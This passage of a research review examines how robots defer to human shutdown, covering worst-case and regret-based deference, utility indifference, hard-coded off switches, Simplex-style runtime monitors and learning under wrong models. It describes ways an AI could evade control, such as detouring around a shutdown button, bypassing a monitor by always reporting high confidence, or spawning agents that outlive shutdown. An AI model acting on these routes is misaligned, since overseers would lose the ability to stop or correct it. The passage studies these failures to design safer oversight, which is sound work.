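Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end their paper by suggesting research on robot policies that are robust to a class of human policies. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have developed such a policy for deference. Dable-Heath and colleagues' method takes a single given rationality parameter. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the person and the robot both know the prior. It notes that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy. A robot that allowed for a class of policies would therefore have a different posterior for each policy after every action.

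The closest recent work is about physical safety. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), a robot chooses its movements assuming that the person nearby will respond in the worst possible way. This problem is intractable to solve exactly with many continuous actions, and a solution to a simplified version may not be robust in the original. The approach also can't be applied unchanged to the off switch, because a person who always made the worst choice would approve only harmful actions, and no robot would defer to her. The set of models therefore has to exclude such people.

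In Neth's hotel example, the error rate at which the robot stops deferring depends heavily on which people the class includes. The more confident robot stopped deferring at 1.2% if its owner's mistakes were equally likely whatever the room was worth, and at about 8% if she erred mostly when little was at stake. If she errs only by refusing the rooms she would like most, the threshold drops to 0.56%, because each of those refusals loses nearly 90 and errors at that rate cancel the gain of 0.5 that perfect answers would bring. A robot that must allow for anyone with a given error rate has to use this lowest threshold. Making the robot robust to more kinds of people, with its prior unchanged, therefore makes it less willing to defer.

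The robot might start with a large class of models and narrow it as it watches its owner, as Ho's controller narrows the range of a. But the designer still has to supply part of the class. *The Veto Variable* cites the finding that nobody can infer both reward and rationality from behaviour without normative assumptions. For example, someone who always picks what she likes behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what she dislikes.

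### Worst-case choice in the off-switch game

Robustness to a wrong prior has the opposite effect. Take the two-outcome game again, where a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 100. Instead of believing that p is 0.999, the robot now allows that p could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.999. It makes the worst-case choice, picking the option whose worst result over this uncertainty set is best. Acting and deferring are both worth least when p is 0.5. If the person errs 5% of the time, the worst cases are:

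- acting: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45
- deferring: 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.25
- switching itself off: 0

So the robot defers and avoids the loss that the robot with a wrong prior suffered earlier, even though it doesn't know how often its prior is wrong. Its set doesn't have to be accurate. With an error rate of 5%, the robot prefers deferring to acting as long as the set includes some p below about 0.995. But if the designer thought that p had to be at least 0.999, the robot would act unasked, as before.

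If the person's error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the worst case for deferring becomes 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = −6, so the robot switches itself off. It does this whenever her error rate might exceed 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Switching off is safe, but if p is really 0.999 and she errs 5% of the time, the robot gives up about 9.5 per decision by not deferring to her.

These examples assume that stopping costs nothing. But switching off a car in the fast lane or a surgical robot in the middle of an operation could do more harm than letting it continue. Suppose the person errs 5% of the time, as in the first case, but stopping could cost anything up to 150. A rational person who knew that it would cost 150 would approve even the bad action, because that loses only 100. She therefore means to approve everything, and 5% of the time she presses the switch by mistake. With p = 0.5,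 deferring is worth

0.95 × (−45) + 0.05 × (−150) = −50.25

Acting is still worth −45 in the worst case, so the robot acts without asking. If the person didn't know the cost and kept refusing bad actions, deferring would be even worse, at −72.75.

| What the robot allows for | Acting | Deferring | Switching off | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, stopping is free | −45 | 2.25 | 0 | defer |
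| 5% to 20% errors, stopping is free | −45 | −6 | 0 | switch off |
| 5% errors, stopping costs up to 150 | −45 | −50.25 | −150 | act unasked |

With 5% errors, the robot switches from deferring to acting when the possible loss from stopping reaches 94.5. Choosing by the worst case therefore protects deference only if the robot knows that stopping is reasonably safe. A designer who cautiously widens the uncertainty set to include a remote chance that shutdown is disastrous can produce a robot that won't let anyone shut it down.

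The result also depends on what the designer counts as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give switching off a value of 0 "without loss of generality". This is right for a robot that maximises expected value, since only the differences between its options matter, but not for worst-case choice when the loss from stopping is uncertain. Suppose the robot in the last row of the table measures every option relative to stopping. The worst case is then that stopping causes no loss, which gives −45 for acting, 2.25 for deferring and 0 for switching off, so the robot now defers even though it has exactly the same information.

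One way to avoid this is to compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best option under the same model. In the last case, the largest regret is 47.25 for acting, 8.0 for deferring and 159.9 for switching off. A robot that minimises its largest regret would therefore defer, wherever zero is set. It would also defer in the second case, where the largest regrets are 47.25, 6 and 9.9.

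Kjellqvist and Rantzer cite work by Goel and Hassibi in which controllers that minimise regret may perform excellently on the expected plant and lose only a little robustness. But Ho shows that a bound on regret does not limit a controller's worst peak. In the second case, the regret-minimising robot risks an average loss of 6 that it could have avoided by switching itself off. A designer who needs a firm limit on harm might not accept that risk.

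### Refusing to learn

A robot that allows for several models may also avoid information. Neth points out that this avoidance follows from ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Agents that care especially about the worst case give extra weight to the risk that evidence will mislead them.

For example, suppose the robot knows that p is 0.95, so acting is worth 4.5. Before it decides, it could listen to a stranger who will call the action good or bad. The robot doesn't know how reliable the stranger is, and allows for the answer being right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. If the stranger calls the action good, the probability that it is good could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The range is the same if the stranger calls it bad, because the stranger might nearly always be wrong.

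At 68%, acting is worth about −25. The robot would therefore switch itself off after either answer and get 0. It expects 4.5 if it acts without listening, so it would give up some value to avoid hearing the answer. A robot with a single estimate of the stranger's reliability would never do this, provided it met the other conditions of Good's theorem.

A referee suggested to Neth that designers could avoid building such agents. He replied that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want their machines to be so too. He also sees a more general dilemma, since the strong assumptions that allow interesting guarantees may not hold for real systems, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more systems. Robust control faces the same trade-off when a larger uncertainty set leaves fewer controllers, or none, that work for every model in it.

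### Letting options be incomparable

Worst-case choice still ranks every option, but Benavoli and colleagues argue in a December 2025 paper that safe robots must be able to handle incomplete preferences. A person with such preferences may think that neither of two options is better, yet not consider them equally good. In one of the paper's examples, a company decides whether to refund a customer, and each outcome combines a sum of money with whether the company followed its returns policy. Someone might be unable to say whether saving a few euros is worth breaching the policy.

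Their argument builds on their result that people forced to choose between options they can't compare look irrational to the robot, which can then stop deferring to them. If people could answer that neither option was better, the robot would not mistake their indecision for error, but it would still need to represent its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues found in their earlier paper on signalling games that representing uncertainty remained necessary for deference to a person of limited rationality, even when payoffs had several dimensions.

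A robot with many models could use the same idea instead of choosing by the worst case. It would prefer one option to another only if that option were better under every model in the set, and it would ask the person whenever asking was better under some models but not others. Under this rule, the robot would defer in all three cases in the table. Even when the loss from stopping might be 150, the set includes models in which stopping causes no loss and asking is better than acting.

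Incomplete preferences only leave the robot without a preference for acting. For the robot to defer, the designer also has to add the instruction to ask. The rule fails if the set of models is too narrow. If p is at least 0.999 in every model, the person errs 5% of the time, and stopping itself causes no loss, then acting is better than asking under every model, and the robot doesn't ask.

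## The view that shutdown should not depend on the robot's beliefs

Even if the designer repairs the robot's model or replaces it with a set of models, the robot still decides for itself whether to let a person stop it. Carey pointed out that such a robot is least reliable when people most need to stop it, and would instead make shutdown depend only on a small, simple module whose code engineers could rigorously verify. The button would then work even if the prior, the reward function or the robot's way of classifying actions contained serious errors.

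He doubts that designers can get everything else right. A real robot would rely on many approximations, and each would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings.

Tests can miss errors too. Milli and colleagues suggested a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how well its model predicts them. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial the person always orders the good action, and the robot passes because it predicts her orders perfectly. When it acts on its own judgement after the trial, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

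### A shutdown command the robot can't refuse

In Carey's earlier games, a robot with a sign error in its reward function took a risky action and ignored the order to stop. Carey then hard-codes the shutdown command, so the robot always obeys it but otherwise acts on its own beliefs. The person can now order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky path. A working robot obeys the first order, which is worth 1 to her. A faulty robot disobeys it but then shuts down, which is worth 0. Since 10% of robots are faulty, she gets 0.9 on average.

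She can do better by using what she knows about θ, which determines whether the risky action is worth 2 or −50. When it is worth 2, she orders it and lets the robot finish. When it is worth −50, she orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys. This gives her an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. The same orders without an override would give her −1.05, even though the reward function is wrong just as often in both cases.

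The gain disappears if the robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work. A faulty robot expects a shutdown order only as one of the person's rare mistakes, which it puts at under 1% of orders. By its own estimate, it would lose at most 54 units from a mistaken shutdown, so its expected loss is at most about half a unit. If the detour loses it nothing, even that small expected loss is a reason to take it. The person then loses on average again, whatever policy she follows. A robot that could ignore the order would not need the detour, so hard-coding obedience gives the robot a new reason to avoid the button.

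### Why rewards for shutdown are brittle

A designer might try to remove that reason by giving the robot a large reward for shutting down. But a working robot would receive the same reward, so it would shut down too, and the person would get 0.

A more careful method, called utility indifference, compensates the robot for being shut down by giving it the utility it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simplest version, the compensation equals what the robot expects once it has reached the point where the button works, so it loses nothing by being shut down there. If the detour would leave the robot even slightly worse off, the robot doesn't take it, and the person can get 0.9 again. But if the robot would gain slightly from the detour, for example by using the button's hardware for something else, it takes the detour, and the person's best possible average is negative.

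| Carey's game with a hard-coded shutdown command | What a faulty robot does | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| No way around the button | shuts down when told | 0.9 with a simple policy |
| The robot can avoid the button | avoids it | negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as a working robot does | 0 |
| Indifference, avoiding the button costs a little | shuts down when told | 0.9 with the same policy |
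| Indifference, avoiding the button pays a little | avoids it | negative |

The designer could instead set the compensating reward equal to what the robot would get by avoiding shutdown altogether. The robot would then be exactly indifferent, so its preferences wouldn't determine what it does. If it broke ties by asking the person, it would have to ask whenever shutdown was possible. Carey notes that this defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy, but he doesn't offer a solution.

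Carey and Everitt (2023) also note in *Human Control* that, before any order arrives, an indifferent robot plans as if no shutdown order will come, so it may create other agents that keep working after it stops. A later method, causal indifference, makes the robot plan for both possibilities while ignoring its influence over which occurs. The robot then has a reason to remain able to shut down, but no reason to tell the person what she needs to know.

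### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have long used components they can't verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates how with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been verified. A checker prevents the fast program from changing any entries and then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

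The Simplex architecture applies this method to control. A complex controller normally runs the plant, a simple verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. The module checks only that the simple controller could still recover the plant after a command, since it often can't determine whether the command is the right one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a backup based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the backup can handle.

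*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the switching rule with a car driving towards a wall. A car whose brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second can stop within a distance d only if its speed is at most √(2bd). With b = 8 and the wall 25 metres away, the limit is 20 metres per second. Before passing on each command from the complex controller, the decision module calculates the speed and distance that would result. If the car could no longer stop in time, the module applies the brakes instead. The calculation does not use the complex controller's beliefs.

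The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### What a backup controller needs

The method requires a known safe state and a way to reach it. A car can stop at the side of the road. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can circle safely, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

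It also requires a good enough model of the plant. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 14 metres per second even though the decision module worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model. An override can therefore fail for the same reason as the adaptive controllers of Rohrs and colleagues. But a model of the plant is much smaller than a model of what a person wants, and engineers can test brakes in the rain. They can also set the speed limit low enough for the weakest braking they expect.

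The override's own parts must also work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the safety controller or the decision module fails to run correctly, the guarantee no longer holds.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup controller doesn't need to be verified in advance. At each step, the backup controller proposes a plan that begins with the complex controller's next command and should keep the system safe indefinitely. If the plan passes the decision module's check, the module stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise, the module continues with the last plan that passed. The system therefore always has a safe plan, provided that it started with one and the module checks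 correctly.

In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks caused a collision when they flew the aircraft directly. With the checks in place, the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart. The proof still depends on an accurate model of the plant. It also holds for a module that rejects every new plan, which would be safe but useless.

### A monitor that doesn't rely on the controller

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that the safety guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does, provided three conditions are met. The controller must be able to act only through the monitor, a certified fallback must take over when the monitor rejects a proposal, and the monitor must be reliable about the whole set of actions it would allow. Under these conditions, the bound on the probability of a safety violation stays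 the same even if someone replaces the controller with a hostile one partway through.

The third condition matters because a controller can propose dangerous actions repeatedly. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions. If its errors are independent and the controller proposes ten dangerous actions, the monitor has a 40% chance of approving at least one. With fifty proposals, the chance is 92%.

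Wan and colleagues also consider a monitor that waives its check when the controller reports high confidence. A hostile controller would bypass this monitor by always reporting high confidence. A robot that stops deferring once it is sure enough of its action avoids the person's check in much the same way. This can fail even if the robot isn't hostile, because a wrong prior can make it just as confident. Carey's game with the detour violates the first condition because it lets the robot act in a way the override doesn't cover.

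A monitor also needs enough information to tell whether an action is safe. Suppose an action is safe in one situation but dangerous in another, and the monitor cannot tell the two apart. If it approves the action at most 5% of the time in the dangerous situation, it will also reject the action at least 95% of the time in the safe one. The system can still operate safely if the designer rules out the dangerous situation in advance, or if the monitor allows only actions that are safe in both situations and otherwise uses the fallback.

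Carey's override instead relies on a person to detect the problem. A decision module can calculate that a car is about to hit a wall, but it has no similar formula for an action that its owner would regret. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still uses Simplex as the basis for checking learned controllers while they run. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to agents built on language models an open question.

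### Conditions for benefiting from a shutdown order

Carey and Everitt define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions:

- Obedience: the robot, including any agents it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- Vigilance: the robot behaves so that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be worse off if it continued.
- Caution: shutting down is never worse on average than a neutral outcome, which they set at 0.

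Together, the conditions guarantee that the person doesn't lose on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the robot to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has an average value of at least 0 under the caution condition. Without that condition, a robot could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

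None of the conditions requires the robot to have a correct prior, but they do require that the person never miss a case where she needs shutdown, though she may ask for it too often. In the two-outcome game, a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 100. If half the actions are bad, and she refuses 20% of the good ones but catches every bad one, she gets 4 on average. If she also approves 20% of the bad ones, she gets −6.

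Carey and Everitt also compare obedience with guessing correctly. A chatbot might manipulate its user, work out what the user really wants, and do the opposite of what the user says, yet still shut down whenever it should. But if the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the same behaviour would be worth −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. They prove that an obedient robot that ensures vigilance does at least as well as shutting down even if the person's values change, as long as she remains vigilant.

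They propose an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to the three conditions. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person, and that a designer who could specify this exactly could build a robot to maximise it instead. They suggest approximations, such as training the robot to explain the consequences of its plans and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Whether these are accurate enough is an open question.

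### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts deference into the robot's objective. In order of priority, the robot's goals are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for failing to wait.

In the two-outcome game, acting can't be worth over 10 more than deferring, whatever the robot believes about the action and the person. A bonus of more than 10 for deferring therefore removes the deference threshold, because the robot prefers deferring to acting at any level of confidence. The robot earns the bonus for waiting, not for being switched off, so unlike the robot with a large shutdown reward, it has no incentive to shut itself down.

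However, the robot still uses its own beliefs about the state of the world to calculate how well it keeps the switch working and avoids irreversible effects. If it wrongly believes that an action leaves the switch intact, it expects no penalty for that action, even if the action breaks the switch.

The guarantee for a series of decisions is much more limited than the one for a single decision. It requires each safety margin to exceed a bound on what the robot could gain later. With ranked weights, the margins can meet this requirement only if the robot values a reward one step away less than a ninth as much as an immediate one. The bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each further step.

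The paper also proves that a robot can meet the single-step criteria for accepting correction and still leave people worse off. To guarantee a benefit, the paper assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do.

### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let the AI and the person learn when oversight is worthwhile. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, while the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee. They exclude overrides when the AI acts without asking, to represent settings where people can't intervene by force. Their proposal therefore relies on the AI's willingness to defer.

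In this game, the person and the AI receive the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The AI can't gain from acting more independently unless the person gains too. If some way of playing avoids every unsafe action, there is a safe way of playing that uses the least oversight. These results assume the designer has correctly specified which actions are unsafe. A sign error in the penalty, like the one in Carey's games, would reward unsafe actions and could remove the AI's reason to ask.

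In the first test, an AI trained on a simple map had to cross a new version containing lava. The person could recognise the danger but corrected the AI only by choosing a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end each player intervened in about 28% of steps. In a second test, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, a language model played the person, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would behave.

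Overman and Bayati also bound the loss on the AI's original task. If each correction loses at most ε compared with the AI's usual behaviour, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10. For shutdown, the bound holds only if stopping is nearly as good as continuing.

### When the person is wrong

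Stopping a robot that was right loses value. In the earlier example, the owner lost about 0.4 in value per decision because a robot that was correctly 99.9% sure of its action always deferred to her. Carey and Everitt add that users may make harmful requests, and that designers may need to limit their control.

Part of the reply is that a robot can have an override without having to ask about everything. In Carey's game, the robot follows its own judgement until someone orders it to shut down. Suppose that in the two-outcome game the robot acts without asking, and a person with an emergency switch stops half of the bad actions in time and 0.1% of the good ones by mistake. If the robot is right that 99.9% of its actions are good, the switch raises the average payoff slightly, from 9.89 to 9.93. If only half are good, the switch cuts the average loss by more than half, from 45 to about 20.

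Making shutdown independent of the robot's beliefs works only if the person notices the danger in time, rarely presses the switch by mistake, and can stop the robot safely. Safely stopping a system that runs an electricity network may take more than cutting the system's power. Carey and Everitt think a good shutdown should end the system's influence and return control to people responsibly.

Designers of the F-16 system faced a similar trade-off between missed dangers and needless interventions. They ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, and they let the pilot interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. To decide when the system should intervene, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers counted a recovery as a nuisance unless it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One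 pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection in a real emergency.

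## Whether more feedback corrects a wrong model or entrenches it

Feedback could repair a robot's wrong model because the person should eventually do something the model didn't predict, and the robot can then revise it. This works only if the error shows up in the data and the robot responds by becoming less confident in its model. Otherwise, more feedback can make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

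### The closest wrong model

When a learner's model is correct, enough data normally concentrate its posterior on the truth. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a model that excludes the truth narrows to a set that may contain several possibilities, and may never settle among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior concentrates near the possibilities closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the true distribution.

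Suppose a robot's action is good 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time, for a reason the robot can't represent. A person who knows the reason always judges the action correctly. The robot considers only two hypotheses, "always good" and "always bad", and starts out treating them as equally likely. It assumes that the person errs 10% of the time. It obeys her for ten rounds, and she approves the action seven times and refuses it three times.

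An approval is nine times as probable under "always good" as under "always bad", and a refusal is one-ninth as probable. Seven approvals and three refusals therefore give odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, for "always good". With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, as before, the robot now defers only if it thinks the person errs less than 0.15% of the time. It thinks she errs 10% of the time, so it stops asking. It expects to gain 9.98 each time it acts, but the true average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, compared with 7 if it had asked her.

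A longer trial makes the robot more confident that the action is always good. The divergence from the truth is 0.15 for "always good" and 1.03 for "always bad", so each round multiplies the odds in favor of "always good" by e^0.88, or about 2.4, on average. After 100 rounds with the same proportions, the odds exceed 10³⁸ to 1. If the action were bad exactly half the time, both hypotheses would be equally far from the truth, and the odds would wander at random. The robot would sometimes be almost certain that the action was always good and sometimes that it was always bad.

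### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A posterior compares the hypotheses only with one another. To find out whether any of them fits, the robot has to compare the data with the predictions of the hypothesis it favours. "Always good" predicts one refusal in ten rounds. Under that hypothesis, three or more refusals in ten rounds would occur about 7% of the time, so the first ten rounds are weak evidence against it. Thirty or more refusals in a hundred rounds would occur about once in 40 million runs of that length. The hundred rounds that make the robot almost certain of "always good" also show that neither hypothesis is right.

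Letting the robot learn the person's error rate, instead of fixing it at 10%, hides the problem in this example. The best-fitting rate is 30%, because a person who errs that often would refuse an always-good action three times in ten, as happened here. The odds for "always good" fall to about 30 to 1 and the deference threshold rises to 25%, but the robot now estimates that the person errs 30% of the time, so it still overrides her. The number of refusals also no longer looks suspicious. In the same way, the car's controller accounted for the headwind by changing its estimate of the car's mass.

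The robot would have to collect a different kind of data, for example by asking her again about the three cases she refused. If her refusals were random errors, she would refuse each case again only 30% of the time, so the chance of three repeated refusals would be 2.7%. If she had a reason, she would refuse all three again. This check can detect only random errors, since a person with a consistent bias would also repeat her answers.

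Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, gave a robot arm another way to notice a bad fit. In their example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. The push also changes the arm's height slightly, so an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the arm nearer the table. Their robot calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. If she pushed much harder than that, she was probably correcting something else. With β as a measure of noise, the estimate is

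β = 2(E − E₀)/k

where E is the effort of her push (the sum of the squared torques), E₀ is the smallest effort that would have been enough, and k is the number of torques. The larger this β, the less the robot learns from the push.

One experiment recorded pushes from 12 people, each trying to correct one feature. The estimated β was significantly lower when the robot knew about that feature. Pushes meant for an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody intended.

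In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations. The robot found the right weights with high confidence after a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, and with lower confidence after a real person's less exact one. After a perfect demonstration of a feature missing from its model, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, with the lowest possible confidence in each.

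The method has an acknowledged limit. The more a robot's hypotheses can express, the more easily it can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. Each input may fit some hypothesis, and it becomes clear only after many more inputs that no single hypothesis fits them all. So adding features, which made Milli and colleagues' robots more obedient, can also make the features still missing harder to detect.

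A robot that notices a bad fit also has to respond sensibly. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask what she means. They say a robot doing its own task near a person may be right to ignore corrections it can't explain. That rule would be dangerous for shutdown orders, because the robot would ignore an order given for a reason missing from its model.

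### When actions shape the data

A learner's actions often affect what it observes. Learning under a wrong model can then end in what economists call a Berk-Nash equilibrium. As Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define it in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, the agent acts optimally given its belief, and that belief is the best fit to the data its own actions produce, among the beliefs it considers possible. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) uses this idea to study when agents who learn from data within a wrong model can do at least as well as others.

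When an agent's model is wrong, learning from feedback can make its decisions worse. The main example in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) is an overconfident team member. When the team's results disappoint him, he blames his teammates and takes more control, which lowers the results further and seems to confirm his view of them.

The following numbers fit their simplest version. A manager's ability is 5 and his team's is 10. Output is the sum of the two, minus 0.8 for each unit by which the amount he delegates differs from the team's true ability. He starts by delegating 10, so output is 15. But he is certain that his own ability is 6, so he expected 16 and concludes that the team is worse than he thought. He then delegates less, output falls, and his opinion of the team falls again. This stops when his prediction matches the result:

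| His belief about his own ability (truly 5) | Can he change how much he delegates? | Final belief about the team (truly 10) | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | 9.4 | 15 |
| 6 | yes | 5 | 11 |
| 4 | yes | 10.6 | 14.6 |

In the second row, he expects 6 + 5 = 11 and gets 11. Heidhues and colleagues prove that such an agent's beliefs pass a statistical test that compares the noise the agent infers with the true noise, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the agent's beliefs end up further from the truth when mistakes reduce output more. If each unit of error reduced output by 0.9 instead of 0.8, the manager would come to believe that his team's ability was 0, and output would fall to 6.

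The underconfident manager in the last row does much better because his mistake corrects itself. He delegates slightly too much, and the resulting loss lowers his opinion of the team again. An overconfident agent can also end up acting optimally if the best action depends only on the combined effect of the two abilities, because its errors about them then cancel out. The maximum-likelihood robot copes with a wrong β for a similar reason.

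An agent might escape a wrong model by comparing it with others. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that switches to a rival model when the rival fits the data better by a set factor. In the ten-round example, a rival in which the action is bad 30% of the time ends up fitting 4.6 times as well as "always good", and after a hundred rounds it fits about 5 million times as well. A robot that had this rival and kept asking would therefore eventually switch.

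But Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every rival, including the true one, if it leads the agent to actions whose results it predicts correctly and the agent's beliefs are already entrenched. For example, very pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and so never see anything that contradicts them, while very optimistic investors trade and gradually learn what the market is like. If the agent's prior is broad enough, some rival is certain to displace the wrong model. Adding ever more rivals isn't a solution, though, because one of them may fit the noise so well that the agent abandons even a true model.

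Like the pessimistic investor, a robot that underrates its owner's judgement stops asking her, so it never hears the answers that could correct its mistake. A robot that overrates her keeps asking and has a chance to discover its error. In the ten-round example, the robot stops asking while the evidence against its model is still weak. It could still learn from the results of acting, but only if it can see the harm or someone reports it.

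### How good control can starve a controller of data

An adaptive controller can run out of useful data because it is working well. Suppose a controller heats a room, and its model of the temperature is

next y = (1 − c)y + bu

Here y is the number of degrees above the outdoor temperature, u is the heating power, c is the fraction of the warmth lost each minute, and b is the effect of one unit of power. The true values are c = 0.2 and b = 2. Each minute, the controller sets the power so that its current estimates predict 20 degrees for the next minute.

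Once the room reaches 20 degrees, the power stays at 2. From these constant readings, the controller can determine only the ratio b/c, which is 10. Estimates of c = 0.08 and b = 0.8 fit the readings just as well as the true values, and the controller holds the room at 20 degrees with either pair. If it gives less weight to old data, as it must to follow a changing plant, measurement noise can lower both estimates together, and the readings can't be used to correct them.

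When both estimates have fallen to a fraction κ of their true values, the controller multiplies any deviation from the target by 1 − 1/κ each minute. The loop becomes unstable once κ falls below one half. At κ = 0.4, for example, the factor is −1.5, so a deviation of 0.1 degrees becomes −0.15, then 0.225, and keeps growing.

The instability then supplies the missing data, because the temperature and the power no longer vary in a fixed proportion and the controller can estimate b and c separately. The estimates return to roughly the right values and the room settles at 20 degrees. Once the readings are constant again, the estimates start to drift, and this cycle, known as bursting, can repeat.

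Persistent excitation prevents the drift. For this controller, it means that there is a number of minutes T and a positive number α such that, over every stretch of T minutes, the sum of

(v₁y + v₂u)²

is at least α for every choice of v₁ and v₂ with v₁² + v₂² = 1. In other words, no fixed combination of temperature and power stays at or near zero for long. In the settled room, y − 10u is always zero, so the condition fails. Test signals like those Åström suggested would restore it, at the cost of a less steady temperature.

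The heater recovers from each burst because its model has the right form. If the model left out fast dynamics, as in the example of Rohrs and colleagues, the oscillations could produce data at the frequencies where the model is wrong.

### Varied questions for people

A robot that learns from people also needs varied evidence, and someone who is just doing a task may not provide it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so her distance from the laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. In the paper's model, her behaviour depends only on the weight she gives a feature multiplied by how carefully she attends to it. The robot can't work out the two numbers separately from their product, just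 as b and c can't be worked out from the ratio b/c in the heated room.

Their robot looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, uses a language model to rule out irrelevant ones, and tells the person which feature it is unsure about. It then asks for new demonstrations that take this feature into account. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The researchers measured the change in the quality of the behaviour the robot learned, as a share of the range from the worst to the best available:

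| What the robot did before asking for more demonstrations | Change |
|---|---|
| nothing | −0.018 |
| showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 |
| named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The changes were small, but more demonstrations made the robot worse unless it named the feature it needed to learn about. All the participants had heard beforehand that the distance to the laptop mattered. The researchers also always gave the robot the right feature to name, so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot asks about the wrong one.

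A robot can also ask people to choose between two options. Merker, Walker and Bobu point out in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) that if a person attends only to the features the robot is unsure about, the robot learns nothing from a question whose two options agree on those features. They therefore give the robot a prior that is confident about the features people taught well and flat for those they neglected, which steers its questions towards the neglected ones. In simulations, this improved the learned behaviour by 13% after five questions and by 11% after ten, compared with the standard method.

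When the robot told simulated people to attend only to one neglected feature, its performance rose at first and then fell, because their answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. Some participants in the accompanying user study complained of a similar problem, and one wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

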